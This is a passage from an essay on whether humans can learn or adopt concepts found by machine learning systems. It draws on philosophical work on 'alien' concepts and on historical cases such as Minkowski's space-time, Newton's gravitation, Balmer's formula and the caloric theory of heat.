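In 1988 the computer scientist Donald Michie proposed judging machine learning partly by its effect on people. A system meets his weak criterion if its predictions improve with more data. It meets the strong criterion if it also expresses what it has learned in explicit symbols. It meets the ultra-strong criterion if it also teaches people what it has learned, so that they perform better than they would after studying only the data.

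Stephen Muggleton, Ute Schmid and colleagues tested this criterion in 2018 using inductive logic programming, in which a computer learns logical rules from examples and background knowledge. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) mentions an early use of the method in drug design, where it learned rules relating the structure of molecules to how they bind to an enzyme. In one of the 2018 experiments, people failed to learn a relationship from a set of examples but could apply it correctly once they had the computer's definition. In another, people found programs harder to understand when the programs were more complex or contained invented relations with meaningless names. A new word may therefore hinder people until they know how to use it.

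Muggleton and other colleagues found in 2021 that machine teaching can also do harm. They taught people a simple two-player game using rules a computer had learned. People taught this way did better than those who learned unaided if the rules were simple enough to follow and saved them enough work, and worse otherwise.

The grandmasters learned from examples alone, but examples weren't enough for Muggleton's participants, who needed a definition. That definition used terms they already understood, so it was a translation. Michie's criterion gives no reason to prefer teaching over translation, since either can improve human performance. Meeting the criterion also doesn't show that a concept is real. If pathologists learned from the network to recognise group E, they would predict survival better at that hospital, even if they had only learned to spot samples frozen late.

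### Naming a concept without grasping it

Scientists might hope to introduce a word for a new concept without teaching the concept. Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, imagine a community where people have begun to die younger and nobody knows why. A computer searches medical records, weather data, traffic data and much else, and identifies one crucial factor. This factor is present in some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent spell of high pressure, and no human word or description fits it.

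People could look for a *bridge*, a concept of their own that is similar to the machine's or covers part of it, as a verbal description captures part of a painting. Or they could *integrate* the concept by adding a word for it to their language, such as "gloobish". Cappelen and Dever distinguish two ways of doing this. "Gloobish" might mean "has the feature that the computer picks out when its red light flashes". This definition is easy to stipulate but tells people almost nothing. Someone who knows no Greek could likewise stipulate that "iliadic" means whatever a certain passage of Homer means. Alternatively, "gloobish" might mean the feature itself, and the computer would come up only in an explanation of how the word got that meaning.

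The difference would matter if the hospital retrained its network. If "D tumour" means "tumour that the network puts in group D", the new network's classifications are correct by definition, but if it names a feature of tumours, the new network can misclassify some of them. Biologists who accept D as real need the second meaning.

Cappelen and Dever are not sure people can achieve this by deferring to a machine. Perhaps deferring requires respecting someone who knows more about the subject, and the machine may not know anything. They suggest that people might instead learn an unfamiliar category from examples. For instance, pathologists could let "D" name whatever 60 particular tumours have in common. This assumes that the tumours share one important feature, and it doesn't guarantee what that feature is. If pathologists did the same with group E, they might end up naming late freezing.

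People can successfully name something without understanding it. In Hilary Putnam's example, someone who cannot tell an elm from a beech can still talk about elms, because other people can tell them apart. But at first, only the network can identify members of group D.

Some machine contents may not even have the form of a human concept. Eklund, in *AI and Alien Languages*, thinks "gloobish" is not very alien. He compares such words with "grue", which the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented for things that are either green and observed before a certain date, or blue and not observed before then. "Grue" is odd, but it works in a sentence just as "green" does. People may be unable to learn some words of this kind in practice, but Eklund would still not call them alien, because he reserves the term for languages with a different structure. Such a language might build its sentences from parts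 that are neither names nor predicates, or it might have nothing that is true or false, only something like rules for updating probabilities. By this standard, group D would not be alien even if no pathologist ever learned it.

People might try to introduce such alien sentences by stipulation. Eklund considers stipulating that "S" is a sentence with no internal structure that is true in exactly the circumstances where "snow is white" is true. A sceptic could say that S lacks structure only on the surface. Similarly, "Socrates Plato" looks like an alien sentence, but if people agree that putting two names side by side means that they name the same thing, it is just an unusual way of saying that Socrates is Plato. Eklund still believes that alien languages are possible, mainly because he finds the arguments against them unconvincing. That leaves open whether any existing network uses one. The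 examples also suggest that stipulation works best for what people can already express, so it can't replace learning.

### Alien concepts and explanatory optimism

If people can neither translate nor learn a machine concept, adding new human concepts won't help. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) define alien concepts as ones that affect a model's behaviour but that humans fundamentally cannot comprehend. They also describe these concepts as effectively untranslatable into human terms, which is a weaker condition because people may be able to learn what they cannot translate.

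Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that few or no important alien concepts exist, which they call the *principle of explanatory optimism*. The strong form is that people could understand everything important to an intelligent system's behaviour, given enough time, good explanations and aids such as external memory. The weak form is that they could understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say they offer no arguments for either form. They argue only that research into the inner workings of networks depends on the weak form, as would any plan to oversee AI by reading its internal states. This dependence is a good reason to investigate the conjecture, but it isn't evidence that the conjecture is true.

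The conjecture is also not yet precise enough to prove. It applies only to systems within some "explanatory complexity class", which Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave for others to define. If someone could exclude from this class any system that people failed to understand, the conjecture could never be false.

They draw an analogy with computers. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory, and perhaps any mind above a certain level can likewise understand any explanation. But simulating something is different from understanding it. A person with enough time and paper could work through all of AlphaZero's arithmetic and choose the same moves without learning any of its concepts.

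The chess study gives the optimists limited support. The team tested only concepts that an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn, and a machine with the same design may learn them much more easily than people do. Even then, the grandmasters failed to improve on five of the 13. But there is still no example to support Schwartz's prediction that machines will rely on concepts no human can ever grasp.

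Such an example would be hard to identify with confidence. The grandmasters had limited time and could not try their own moves to see how AlphaZero would respond, which Schut and colleagues suggest as a better way to learn. With more time or a better method, they might have improved on some of the other five concepts too. If the hospital's pathologists spent a month on group D and still couldn't recognise it, they wouldn't know whether the concept was alien or they needed better lessons.

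## How physicists came to accept space-time

In 1908, the mathematician Hermann Minkowski proposed treating space and time as aspects of a single four-dimensional *space-time*. The concept upset experienced physicists, but physics students now learn it from textbooks. Since scientists came to accept a concept that had no counterpart in their old vocabulary, they might also come to accept concepts found by machines. The strength of this precedent depends on why they accepted space-time and how much of it they could state, teach and use.

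### The interval

An *event* is something that happens at one place and one moment, such as a flash from a lamp. According to Einstein's special theory of relativity, published in 1905, observers who move relative to one another disagree about how far apart two events are and about how much time passes between them. But they all agree on one combination of the two, the *interval* s:

s² = c²t² − x² − y² − z²

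Here t is the time between the events; x, y and z are the distances between them in three perpendicular directions; and c is the speed of light.

Suppose one lamp flashes, and 5 seconds later another lamp flashes 3 light-seconds away. (A light-second is the distance light travels in a second, about 300,000 km, so in these units c is 1.) Then s² = 25 − 9 = 16, and the interval is 4 seconds. A traveller moving at 0.6c covers 3 light-seconds in 5 seconds, and so can pass each lamp just as it flashes. For this traveller both flashes happen in the same place, so the interval consists entirely of time, and the traveller's clock measures 4 seconds between them. Someone moving equally fast in the opposite direction finds that the flashes are 8.5 seconds and 7.5 light-seconds apart, and 72.25 − 56.25 is again 16.

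Ordinary distance works in a similar way. Two surveyors whose maps have north in slightly different directions will disagree about how far east and how far north a church is from a bridge, but they will agree on how far apart the church and bridge are. They regard the distance as a fact about the landscape, and its eastward and northward parts as partly due to the map. All observers agree on the interval between two events, so one can likewise regard it as a fact about the events, and the separate time and distance as partly due to the observer.

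The minus signs make space-time different from a landscape. If a traveller goes 3 light-seconds out and straight back at 0.6c, the traveller's clock records 8 seconds, while a clock that stays at home records 10. The clock at home follows the straight path through space-time, which takes the most clock time, whereas a straight path across a landscape is the shortest. When s² is negative for two events, not even light could get from one to the other, and observers can disagree about which happened first.

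### Relativity before space-time

Einstein did not need any of this in 1905. He assumed that the laws of physics are the same for all observers in uniform motion, and that light has the same speed for all of them. By considering rods, clocks and light signals, he derived the *Lorentz transformation*, which converts one observer's measurements into another's. For motion at speed v in the x direction, its main equations are

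x′ = γ(x − vt) and t′ = γ(t − vx/c²), where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²)

At 0.6c, γ is 1.25. For the two flashes, this gives x′ = 1.25 × (3 − 3) = 0 and t′ = 1.25 × (5 − 1.8) = 4, the same answer as before. Einstein also worked out that a clock taken on a round trip falls behind. The historian Scott Walter, who compares the early versions of the theory in *Minkowski's Modern World* (2010), notes that Einstein called this a "peculiar consequence" and drew no further conclusion about space and time from it.

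The French mathematician Henri Poincaré came closer. *What is missing from Minkowski's "Raum und Zeit" lecture* (Damour, 2008) points out that Poincaré knew in 1905 that the transformation leaves the combination of squares unchanged, and that it can be treated as a rotation in a space of four dimensions. But in 1907 he wrote that rewriting physics this way would mean "much trouble for little profit" (quoted in *The Historical Origins of Spacetime*, Walter, 2014). So the formula was available for several years before anyone claimed that it described the structure of the world.

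Minkowski himself took time to master the idea of space-time. When he presented his programme to the Göttingen mathematicians in November 1907, he defined velocity in four dimensions incorrectly. The fourth component should have been i/√(1 − w²), where w is the speed as a fraction of the speed of light and i is the square root of −1, but he multiplied i by √(1 − w²) instead of dividing. According to Walter, the mistake shows that Minkowski did not yet have the concept of a *worldline*, the path a particle traces through space-time over its whole history. He had corrected it by April 1908, when he published a sixty-page paper with much unfamiliar notation and no diagrams.

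Minkowski was already drawing diagrams in private. In *Minkowski's Geometric Explanation of Lorentz Contraction*, Sauer (2026) studied Minkowski's unpublished lecture notes from early 1908, probably a first draft for a course for schoolteachers. Sauer believes they contain the first geometric derivation of Lorentz contraction, an effect that physicists had found very puzzling.

The Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz had suggested that every moving body shrinks in its direction of motion by a factor of √(1 − v²/c²), which would explain why experiments had failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. Minkowski complained in *Space and Time*, his lecture in Cologne in September 1908, that this contraction came merely as "a gift from above", and he showed how to read it off a diagram. Over time, a rod sweeps out a strip of space-time. To measure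 its length, an observer has to note where both ends are at the same moment, which means cutting across the strip. Observers in relative motion disagree about which events happen at the same moment, so they cut the strip at different angles. For a rod that is 1 light-second long and passes at 0.6c, the slanted cut comes to 0.8 light-seconds. Nothing has squeezed the rod, and an observer travelling with it would measure the other observer's rods as shortened in the same proportion.

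### From Minkowski's notation to a textbook method

Einstein and his collaborator Jakob Laub published the first response, before the Cologne lecture. In *On the Fundamental Electromagnetic Equations for Moving Bodies* (1908), they remarked that Minkowski's April paper made "rather great demands" on its readers' mathematics, and derived essentially the same equations by more elementary means, without using four dimensions. They started from the known equations for matter at rest and used the Lorentz transformation to find the equations for matter in motion.

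Laub was even less impressed in private. In the letter *From Jakob Laub*, Laub (1908) told Einstein that without Einstein's paper, Minkowski's equation for time would seem much like Lorentz's "local time", which had been introduced as a mathematical aid. In other words, Laub thought that the physical meaning came from Einstein's treatment of clocks and that the geometry added none.

The Cologne lecture reached many more people, and physicists disagreed about it. Walter quotes the experimental physicist Max Wien, who reported "a slight brain-shiver" at seeing space and time mixed together in grey chaos. His cousin Willy Wien objected to Minkowski's claim that the facts forced the new geometry on physicists, and insisted that only evidence from nature could settle the question. Mathematicians were overwhelmingly enthusiastic.

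Minkowski died in January 1909, and others made his method usable. The most important was the Munich theorist Arnold Sommerfeld, a friend from his schooldays, who was at first sceptical of Einstein's theory. In 1910 Sommerfeld replaced Minkowski's notation with a four-dimensional version of the vectors that physicists already used, and recommended it because it made troublesome calculations unnecessary. In 1911 Max Laue, who worked in Sommerfeld's institute, extended the method in the first German textbook on relativity. The book was very successful, and its method became standard.

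Laue accepted space-time as a tool but not as real. He called it an "almost indispensable resource" for exact calculation, and assured readers they could use it without believing in a four-dimensional world or being able to picture one. In the sixth edition, published in 1955, he still called Minkowski's claim about the union of space and time an exaggeration. Walter thinks physicists' attitudes shifted towards Minkowski's view in the 1950s, but the evidence for this is anecdotal.

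The number of papers on relativity rose from 32 in 1908 to 95 in 1910, and historians disagree about why. *Hermann Minkowski and the Scandal of Spacetime* (Walter, 2008) lists several suggestions: Minkowski expressed Einstein's ideas more memorably, a mathematician's approval reassured people who doubted the theory was consistent, and Minkowski's talk of a harmony between mathematics and physics suited the philosophical fashion in Germany. Walter's own explanation, which like the others involves no new experimental result, is the scandal of being told that ordinary geometry no longer described the physical world.

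### Einstein's change of mind

According to a well-known story, Einstein dismissed the four-dimensional version of his theory as "superfluous learnedness", but the evidence is second-hand. Weinstein (2012), in *Max Born, Albert Einstein and Hermann Minkowski's Space-Time Formalism of Special Relativity*, traces the remark to a 1982 biography by Abraham Pais, who reported that Einstein had made it to V. Bergmann before 1912. Sommerfeld recalled decades later that Einstein had joked that he no longer understood relativity since the mathematicians had invaded it. Both stories fit the paper with Laub, but Einstein's letters are better evidence of what he thought and when.

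By July 1910 Einstein was already fairly positive about using four dimensions. Einstein (1910) told Sommerfeld that it was an advance comparable to using complex numbers for two-dimensional problems about fluids and electric charges. He added that he had probably expressed himself badly on the subject when they met in Salzburg the previous year. He wrote that the differential equations of physics are symmetrical in the four dimensions, and that knowing this makes them easier to find. But he saw a limit, because the four dimensions do not all play the same part in the solutions physicists care about.

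According to an editors' note to Laub's letter, Einstein rewrote much of his joint work with Laub in four-dimensional notation in 1912, in an article he never published. By then he was trying to extend relativity to gravity. That October, Einstein (1912) expressed "enormous respect for mathematics" in *To Arnold Sommerfeld* and said he had until then considered its subtler parts a luxury.

In the resulting theory, general relativity, the formula for the interval can change from place to place. The coefficients of the squared terms are always c², −1, −1 and −1 in Minkowski's space-time, but in general relativity matter and energy affect the coefficients, which also determine how bodies fall. Einstein completed the theory in November 1915 and found that it explained a small drift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory had not. Einstein (1915) told a colleague that the result gave him "great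 satisfaction". In December, he wrote in *To Moritz Schlick* (Einstein, 1915) that there was no alternative to thinking of the world as a four-dimensional continuum.

In May 1919 British astronomers photographed stars near the Sun during a total eclipse. General relativity predicted that the Sun's gravity would shift the apparent position of a star at the Sun's edge by about 1.75 arcseconds, twice the shift calculated from Newton's theory. The astronomers reported shifts closer to the larger figure, and Einstein became famous around the world.

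In his 1916 account of general relativity, Einstein wrote that Minkowski had made the new theory much easier to reach by recognising the "formal equivalence" of the space and time coordinates. *Einstein Against Singularities* (2024), which contrasts the two men's ways of thinking, notes that this tribute leaves out the geometry. A physicist can recognise that the coordinates enter the equations in the same way and still doubt that the world is a four-dimensional object.

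### Why prediction alone does not explain the acceptance

In 1908, the concept of space-time added no predictions to those that already followed from Einstein's 1905 assumptions. Minkowski himself called Lorentz's contraction hypothesis "completely equivalent" to the new concept. A physicist who cared only about correct numbers could have used the Lorentz transformation and ignored the geometry.

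Minkowski's equations did lead to a new prediction. When an insulating cylinder spins in a magnetic field, charges appear on its surfaces. For materials that respond strongly to magnetism, Minkowski's equations gave a different amount of charge from Lorentz's. The Einstein Papers' editorial note *Electrodynamics of Moving Media* reports that an experiment in 1913 agreed with Minkowski. Einstein had not treated such materials in 1905, but he and Laub derived the equations from his 1905 theory, and it was they, not Minkowski, who worked out this difference. The experiment therefore supported relativity over Lorentz's equations, but it gave no reason to prefer space-time to a version of relativity without it.

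Experiments on fast electrons also gave physicists no reason to prefer Minkowski's version of relativity to Einstein's. Until 1908, Walter Kaufmann's measurements seemed to refute relativity, but late that year new ones by Alfred Bucherer tended to confirm it. This predictive success must have made physicists more willing to take Minkowski seriously, since few would learn a difficult new geometry for a theory they believed to be false.

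A better objection is that the predictions came later. Without general relativity, physicists might remember space-time as an elegant way to calculate. Einstein made his firmest statement about the four-dimensional world within weeks of the Mercury result. So physicists may have accepted space-time as a tool because it was convenient, but as real because of the predictions it eventually led to.

This is probably partly true, but the dates don't fit it well. Sommerfeld wanted to replace absolute space with an "absolute world" in 1910, five years before general relativity. Laue still refused to believe in that world in 1955, long after the eclipse. Einstein's stated reason in the letter to Schlick was that a theory now existed that agreed with all previous experience and whose equations kept their form under any change of space-time coordinates. He did not give a particular prediction as his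 reason.

Before 1915, space-time mainly offered simplicity and unity. It combined the electric and magnetic fields into one object with six components, which different observers divide into electric and magnetic parts differently. Hooker and Hooker doubted that such unity would be of any use to a machine that already predicted well. It helped Einstein, because knowing that the equations were symmetrical in four dimensions made it easier to look for new ones. A physicist in 1910 who judged the versions with and without space-time only by their predictions would have had no reason to choose the space-time version, which proved more useful. We can't know whether Einstein would have found general relativity without space-time.

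Physicists could say what space-time was before it yielded predictions of its own, whereas the invented hospital's group D already predicts survival although nobody can say what it is. Space-time is therefore a poor precedent for accepting a category on the basis of its predictions. It is a better precedent for hoping that an unfamiliar concept will lead to new discoveries, but physicists could pursue that hope by working with the equations.

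### A new concept defined by familiar measurements

In one respect, space-time supports those who oppose strict translation, because the older concepts of space and time could not fully express it. In Newton's physics, all observers agree on how much time passes between two events, so the traveller who passes both lamps would find the events 5 seconds and 0 light-seconds apart. The formula would then give s² = 25 for the traveller and 16 for the person at rest, and they would no longer agree on the interval. The interval is only useful if "time" and "distance" have changed their meaning. Kuhn held that translation can't capture this kind of change.

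A defender of translation could reply that the formula itself gives the definition. The definition needs only clocks, measuring rods and school algebra, and a Newtonian physicist could follow every step. Einstein and Laub also restated a set of Minkowski's equations in more familiar mathematics.

The reply is correct about the procedure. Anyone with suitable instruments could measure the interval, and a sceptic could do so to prove Minkowski wrong. But the Newtonian would not understand why anyone would subtract one square from the other. Einstein and Laub could restate the equations because they already accepted relativity's account of time. So space-time required some teaching, but its teachers could begin with a definition that every physicist could apply. The strict rule would have been harmless here if it required only such a definition, but it would have excluded space-time if it required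 that the old concepts be enough.

Group D currently has no definition of this kind. Even if the hospital published its network's weights, a pathologist couldn't learn from them what to measure without the network, or which change to a tumour would move it from D to B. A physicist can see at once from the formula for the interval that increasing the distance between two events, while keeping the time between them the same, makes s² smaller. A short formula that identified D tumours from a few gene measurements would make D much more like space-time, even if pathologists found it as odd as Max Wien found Minkowski's.

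### Learning to reason with space-time

People can do more with space-time than recognise examples of it. Minkowski used it to find a consequence Einstein had not mentioned. Two or three events that are simultaneous for one observer need not be simultaneous for another. But if four events are simultaneous for one observer and do not all lie in one plane, no observer moving relative to the first can find all four simultaneous. Events stay simultaneous for a moving observer only if they lie in a plane at right angles to the motion, and no plane contains all four.

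This meets the standard of understanding that Krenn and colleagues took from de Regt and Dieks, which requires people to recognise a theory's consequences without exact calculation. It doesn't require them to picture four dimensions. Laue thought nobody could, and told his readers not to let that frighten them. They could work with the symbols, or draw diagrams that left out one or two dimensions of space.

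Learning the concept also changed what some experts believed about time. In a lecture at Göttingen in April 1909, Poincaré acknowledged that moving clocks run slow, though no experiment had yet made it necessary to accept this. He gave no reason, but Walter thinks the acknowledgement reflected scientists' growing appreciation of Einstein's and Minkowski's work.

Max Wien's reaction shows that an expert's initial bewilderment is poor evidence that a concept is beyond human understanding. Some readers of Minkowski's Cologne lecture would have found Schwartz's comparison with a cat learning calculus apt, but a textbook on the subject appeared within three years. Minkowski's notation had caused much of the difficulty.

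However, the physicists had teachers who understood the new concept. Minkowski understood space-time, at least after he had corrected his definition of velocity, and Sommerfeld knew both the new geometry and the habits of physicists well enough to rewrite the geometry to suit those habits. Pathologists trying to learn group D would have no such teacher, because nobody understands D in that way. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's puzzles had no such teacher either, and the researchers who chose the puzzles could not always say what linked them.

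Choosing space-time as the example also introduces selection bias, because space-time is famous because people succeeded in learning it. If some concepts are beyond human understanding, no human could have proposed them, so the history of physics could not contain such failures to compare with Minkowski's success. The precedent shows that a concept can be new, untranslatable in the strict sense and still learnable, but not how many of the concepts inside networks are like that.

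### The dispute over what space-time explains

Philosophers and physicists still disagree about whether space-time explains anything. Minkowski held that a moving rod measures short because of the geometry of space-time. The philosopher Harvey Brown has defended the opposite view since the 2000s. According to *From Humean Laws to a Neo-Kantian Spacetime* (2023), he regards the rule for calculating intervals as merely a codification of how rods and clocks behave. On this view, a rod contracts because of the laws governing the forces between its atoms, and the geometry summarises the result.

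Brown's side asks how a geometrical structure could make a rod do anything, and why matter cannot act back on it. The second question is a problem for special relativity, where space-time is fixed, but less of a problem for general relativity, where matter affects the geometry.

Defenders of the geometrical view point out that steel rods, wooden rods and anything held together by nuclear forces all contract by exactly the same factor. All the known laws of matter have the same symmetry under the Lorentz transformation. These defenders argue that this looks like a remarkable coincidence if geometry is only a summary. Brown's side can reply that the shared symmetry is a basic fact about the laws, and that calling it "geometry" names it without explaining it.

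Physicists can calculate how much a moving rod contracts without a full theory of the rod. *On Bell's dynamical route to special relativity* (2025), which discusses physicist John Bell's derivation of relativistic effects from forces, concedes that no classical theory can describe rods and clocks completely. The symmetry of the full laws, which include quantum mechanics, still guarantees a consistent result. Both sides therefore rely on the symmetry but disagree about whether it needs further explanation.

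The two sides in the dispute over space-time also agree about what every clock and rod will show, so no measurement of this kind can settle it. Physicists have nevertheless taught space-time and used it successfully for more than a century. If pathologists learned to recognise D tumours and found a simple formula for them, they might still argue about whether D is a single disease that explains why these patients die or a convenient summary of several processes that tend to occur together. Unlike the two sides in the space-time dispute, they could probably design an experiment to find out.

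## Other predictive concepts in the history of science

Physicists could define space-time before it led to any predictions of its own. Newton's gravitation, Balmer's formula for the light of hydrogen and matrix mechanics are closer precedents for the invented hospital's group D. When they were new, scientists used them because they predicted well, although nobody could explain why they worked. By contrast, scientists had a clear picture of caloric, the supposed fluid of heat, and it helped them correct a famous calculation, but caloric does not exist.

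### Gravity without a mechanism

In the *Principia* of 1687, Isaac Newton proposed that any two bodies attract each other. In modern notation, the force is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between the bodies and G is a constant. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as a stone on the ground, so it should accelerate towards the Earth 3,600 times less than a falling stone does. A stone accelerates at 9.8 metres per second per second, and 9.8 divided by 3,600 is about 0.0027. The size of the Moon's orbit and the length of the month give the same figure. The law also accounted for the tides, which Newton had not used in constructing it, as Psillos notes in *Resisting the pessimistic induction*.

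*The Reception of Newton's Principia* (Nauenberg, 2015) reports that Europe's foremost mathematicians and astronomers greatly admired the *Principia*. But the book didn't explain how the Sun could pull on a planet across empty space, and many of Newton's critics wanted a mechanism in which bodies move because other bodies push them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Isaac Newton*, Christiaan Huygens and Gottfried Leibniz thought the theory relied on an "occult" power, and their opposition delayed Newton's influence on the Continent. In the *General Scholium*, added to the second edition in 1713, Newton admitted that he had not found the cause of gravity and refused to guess at one. As *Gravity, Occult Qualities, and Newton's Ontology of Powers* explains, he also replied that gravity was no more mysterious than inertia, which his critics accepted without asking for a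 mechanism.

Huygens accepted that the Sun's pull on the planets weakens with the square of the distance, but not that every particle of matter attracts every other. He understood Newton's law of gravitation well enough to keep one part and reject another. Doctors who can only read off the letter D can't do this with the concept it stands for.

Others could also use the formula to test Newton's law of gravitation in ways he had not, without needing to know what caused gravity. In 1747 the French mathematician Alexis Clairaut calculated that the law accounted for only half of the observed rotation of the Moon's orbit, and proposed adding a small extra term to it. Two years later he found that his own approximations were at fault, and withdrew the term.

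General relativity replaced the force of gravity with the curvature of space-time in 1915, 228 years after the *Principia*. Newton's law is still a very good approximation when gravity is weak and bodies move slowly.

### Balmer's formula

Hydrogen gas in an electric discharge gives off light at only a few wavelengths, which appear as separate lines in its spectrum. Physicists first looked for simple ratios between the wavelengths, like those between musical notes, but according to MacTutor, Arthur Schuster showed in 1881 that this approach was inadequate. Balmer, in *Note on the Spectral Lines of Hydrogen* (1885), found a formula that worked:

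λ = 364.56 nm × n² / (n² − 4)

Balmer's formula gives a wavelength of 656.2 nanometres for n = 3 and 486.1 for n = 4. He had fitted it to Anders Ångström's measurements of four lines, and the largest disagreement was one part in 40,000. For n = 7 the formula gave a line at 396.97 nanometres, which Balmer had never heard of. A colleague, Eduard Hagenbach, told him that astronomers and physicists had already measured this line, along with several lines in the ultraviolet, and these also agreed closely with the formula.

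Anyone who could multiply fractions could use the formula, but Balmer could give no physical reason for the number 364.56. This mattered when he tried to extend it. He suggested that replacing the 4 by 9 or 16 might give further series of lines, with the same number in front. With 9, the longest wavelength would be 833 nanometres. In 1908 Friedrich Paschen found the first lines of the next series in the infrared, and the longest wavelength was 1,875 nanometres. The correct extension follows from a version of the formula named after Johannes Rydberg:

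1/λ = R (1/m² − 1/n²)

Setting m = 2 gives Balmer's lines. In this version, the number in front of Balmer's fraction is m²/R, so it changes from one series to the next. Both versions are equally good fits to the lines Balmer knew, so he could not have determined from his data which one to extend.

In 1913 Niels Bohr proposed that an electron can circle the nucleus only in certain orbits, and that an atom emits light when its electron drops from one orbit to another. This let him calculate the Rydberg constant, R, from the electron's mass, its charge and Planck's constant, to within about 6% of the measured value. *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* (Boge, 2024) cites Bohr's later statement that the Rydberg formula had strongly influenced his model. So the formula, still unexplained at the time, helped Bohr find an explanation for it. Physicists gave up his orbits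 little more than a decade later but kept the formula.

### Matrix mechanics

Werner Heisenberg took the first step away from the orbits in 1925. Nobody had ever observed an electron's orbit, so he worked with what a spectrum does reveal, the frequencies and strengths of the jumps between energy levels. He replaced the electron's position with a table of numbers, in which the entry in row n and column m belongs to the jump between levels n and m. To multiply two such tables A and B, he used the rule

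(AB)ₙₘ = Σₖ Aₙₖ Bₖₘ

which adds up all the ways of getting from n to m through an intermediate level k. The order of multiplication then makes a difference. Heisenberg found this worrying, but Max Born recognised the tables as matrices, which mathematicians had studied for decades. Born and Pascual Jordan wrote the basic rule for the matrices of position q and momentum p as pq − qp = h/2πi, where h is Planck's constant and i is the square root of −1. Within months, Wolfgang Pauli had used the new theory to derive Balmer's formula without any orbits.

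The theory offered no picture of what happens inside an atom. Erwin Schrödinger wrote in 1926 that its difficult algebra and the impossibility of visualising it had discouraged and even repelled him. His own theory described the electron by a wave that allowed only certain energy levels, much as a violin string produces only certain notes. He soon argued that the two theories were mathematically equivalent.

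Schrödinger wanted to picture electrons as ordinary waves in space, but the wave for two electrons needs six dimensions, three for each. Born instead used the wave to calculate the probabilities of measurement results, and physicists still disagree about what, if anything, it represents. Schrödinger's demand for a picture nevertheless led to an equation that most physicists found easier to use than matrices. A pathologist who insists on translating D might benefit science in the same way without ever finding a correct translation.

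### Caloric and the speed of sound

Newton had also calculated the speed of sound. His formula, √(p/ρ), where p is the pressure of the air and ρ its density, gives about 280 metres per second at 0 °C, but the true speed is about 331. Finn's *Laplace and the Speed of Sound* describes how, in 1713, Newton tried to make up the difference. He supposed that particles of air take up a tenth of the distance between their centres and that sound crosses them instantly, then added an allowance for water vapour. This raised his result from 979 to 1,142 feet per second, which agreed with the best measurements of the time. Eighteenth-century physicists rejected his explanation but had no better one.

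By 1802 Pierre-Simon Laplace had found the real cause. Sound compresses air, which heats it. The vibration is too rapid for the heat to escape, so the air pushes back harder than Newton assumed and the wave travels faster. In *On the Speed of Sound in Air and Water* (1816), Laplace explained the heating by caloric, some of which was supposed to be "latent" in air, with no effect on its temperature, until compression released it. He concluded that Newton's speed should be multiplied by √γ, where γ is the heat needed to warm air by one degree at constant pressure divided by the heat needed at constant volume. With the modern value of 1.40 for γ, this raises the speed from 280 to 331 metres per second.

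Laplace had no direct measurement of γ. He used an experiment in which air at 36% higher pressure gave off 24% more heat as it cooled. Reasoning from his theory of caloric, he divided 36 by 24 and got 1.5. At 6 °C this raised Newton's predicted speed of sound from 282 to about 345 metres per second, fairly close to the measured 337. Laplace thought the discrepancy was small enough to settle the matter.

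However, the experiment was wrong. As Finn points out, the heat should also have risen by 36%. Laplace's method would then have given 36/36, or 1, and left Newton's speed unchanged. The errors in the data and the theory happened to offset each other, partly because Laplace had shaped the theory to fit the data. In 1821 he adopted a quite different theory of caloric that fitted the same faulty data.

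In 1823 Laplace finally used a direct measurement of γ, 1.3748, and calculated a speed of 337.7 metres per second, compared with a new measured value of 340.9. This calculation hardly depended on any theory of heat, so physicists could keep the correction when they abandoned caloric around mid-century and came to regard heat as a form of energy.

### Short enough to write down

A rule that scientists must explain a concept before using it would have greatly set back science in the first three cases. Physicists would have had to wait 28 years to use Balmer's formula and more than two centuries to use Newton's law. Even general relativity doesn't explain gravity by mechanical pushes, as Newton's critics wanted. Laplace could say clearly what caloric was and how it behaved, but he was wrong, which shows that an intelligible explanation gives little protection against error.

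These cases are weaker precedents for accepting a concept that people can't state. Newton's law, Balmer's formula and the basic rule of matrix mechanics each fit on one line, and a page or two is enough to explain the properties of caloric. Scientists who disliked these concepts could still learn them and look for their faults. Before computers, a rule with millions of adjustable numbers would have been useless to anyone working with pen and paper. No concept of that kind could have succeeded then, so the history of that period offers no evidence of what usually happens to one.

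### Laudan's argument from abandoned theories

Caloric is also a standard example in the argument against inferring a theory's truth from its success. *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (Laudan, 1981) used this argument against the no-miracles argument, which Rowbottom and colleagues later extended to AI. It lists a dozen theories that worked well in their day although their central terms, as far as we can now tell, referred to nothing. They include the theories of the crystal spheres of ancient astronomy, phlogiston (a substance that burning was supposed to release), caloric and the ether. Augustin Fresnel's ether theory of light even implied a bright spot in the middle of the shadow of a round disc. Siméon Denis Poisson had derived this consequence as an objection to the theory, but François Arago looked for the spot and found it.

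Psillos sets out the argument in three steps. Suppose that today's successful theories are roughly true. Then many earlier theories were not, because they relied on things that, according to today's theories, do not exist. But those earlier theories were successful too, so success is not a reliable sign of truth.

Laudan also estimated that for every successful theory whose central terms refer to something real, there were six whose central terms do not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* questions the basis for this ratio, since Laudan did not choose his examples at random. It describes how Moti Mizrahi instead drew 40 theories at random from a collection of 124. Scientists still accepted 72% of them and had abandoned only 15%. But Mizrahi's result doesn't answer Laudan, who questions whether the theories scientists accept today are true.

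Realists can shorten the list by counting only theories from mature sciences that made novel predictions. This excludes, for example, the theory that an imbalance of four bodily fluids causes disease. Psillos concedes that caloric and the ether remain on it.

### Which parts did the work

Realists usually reply that a theory's success supports only the parts that produced it, and that later theories have kept those parts. Philip Kitcher and Psillos developed versions of this reply in the 1990s. In Psillos's version, a hypothesis H is essential to a prediction if the prediction does not follow from the theory's other assumptions without H, and no other available hypothesis could replace H in deriving it. A replacement must also be reasonable in its own right, so a hypothesis invented with the prediction built in does not count.

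Laplace's claim that heat is a fluid fails this test, because the higher speed of sound still follows if we replace it with the claim that rapid compression heats air. Physicists kept the claim about compression and dropped the one about a fluid, as we would expect if the reply is right.

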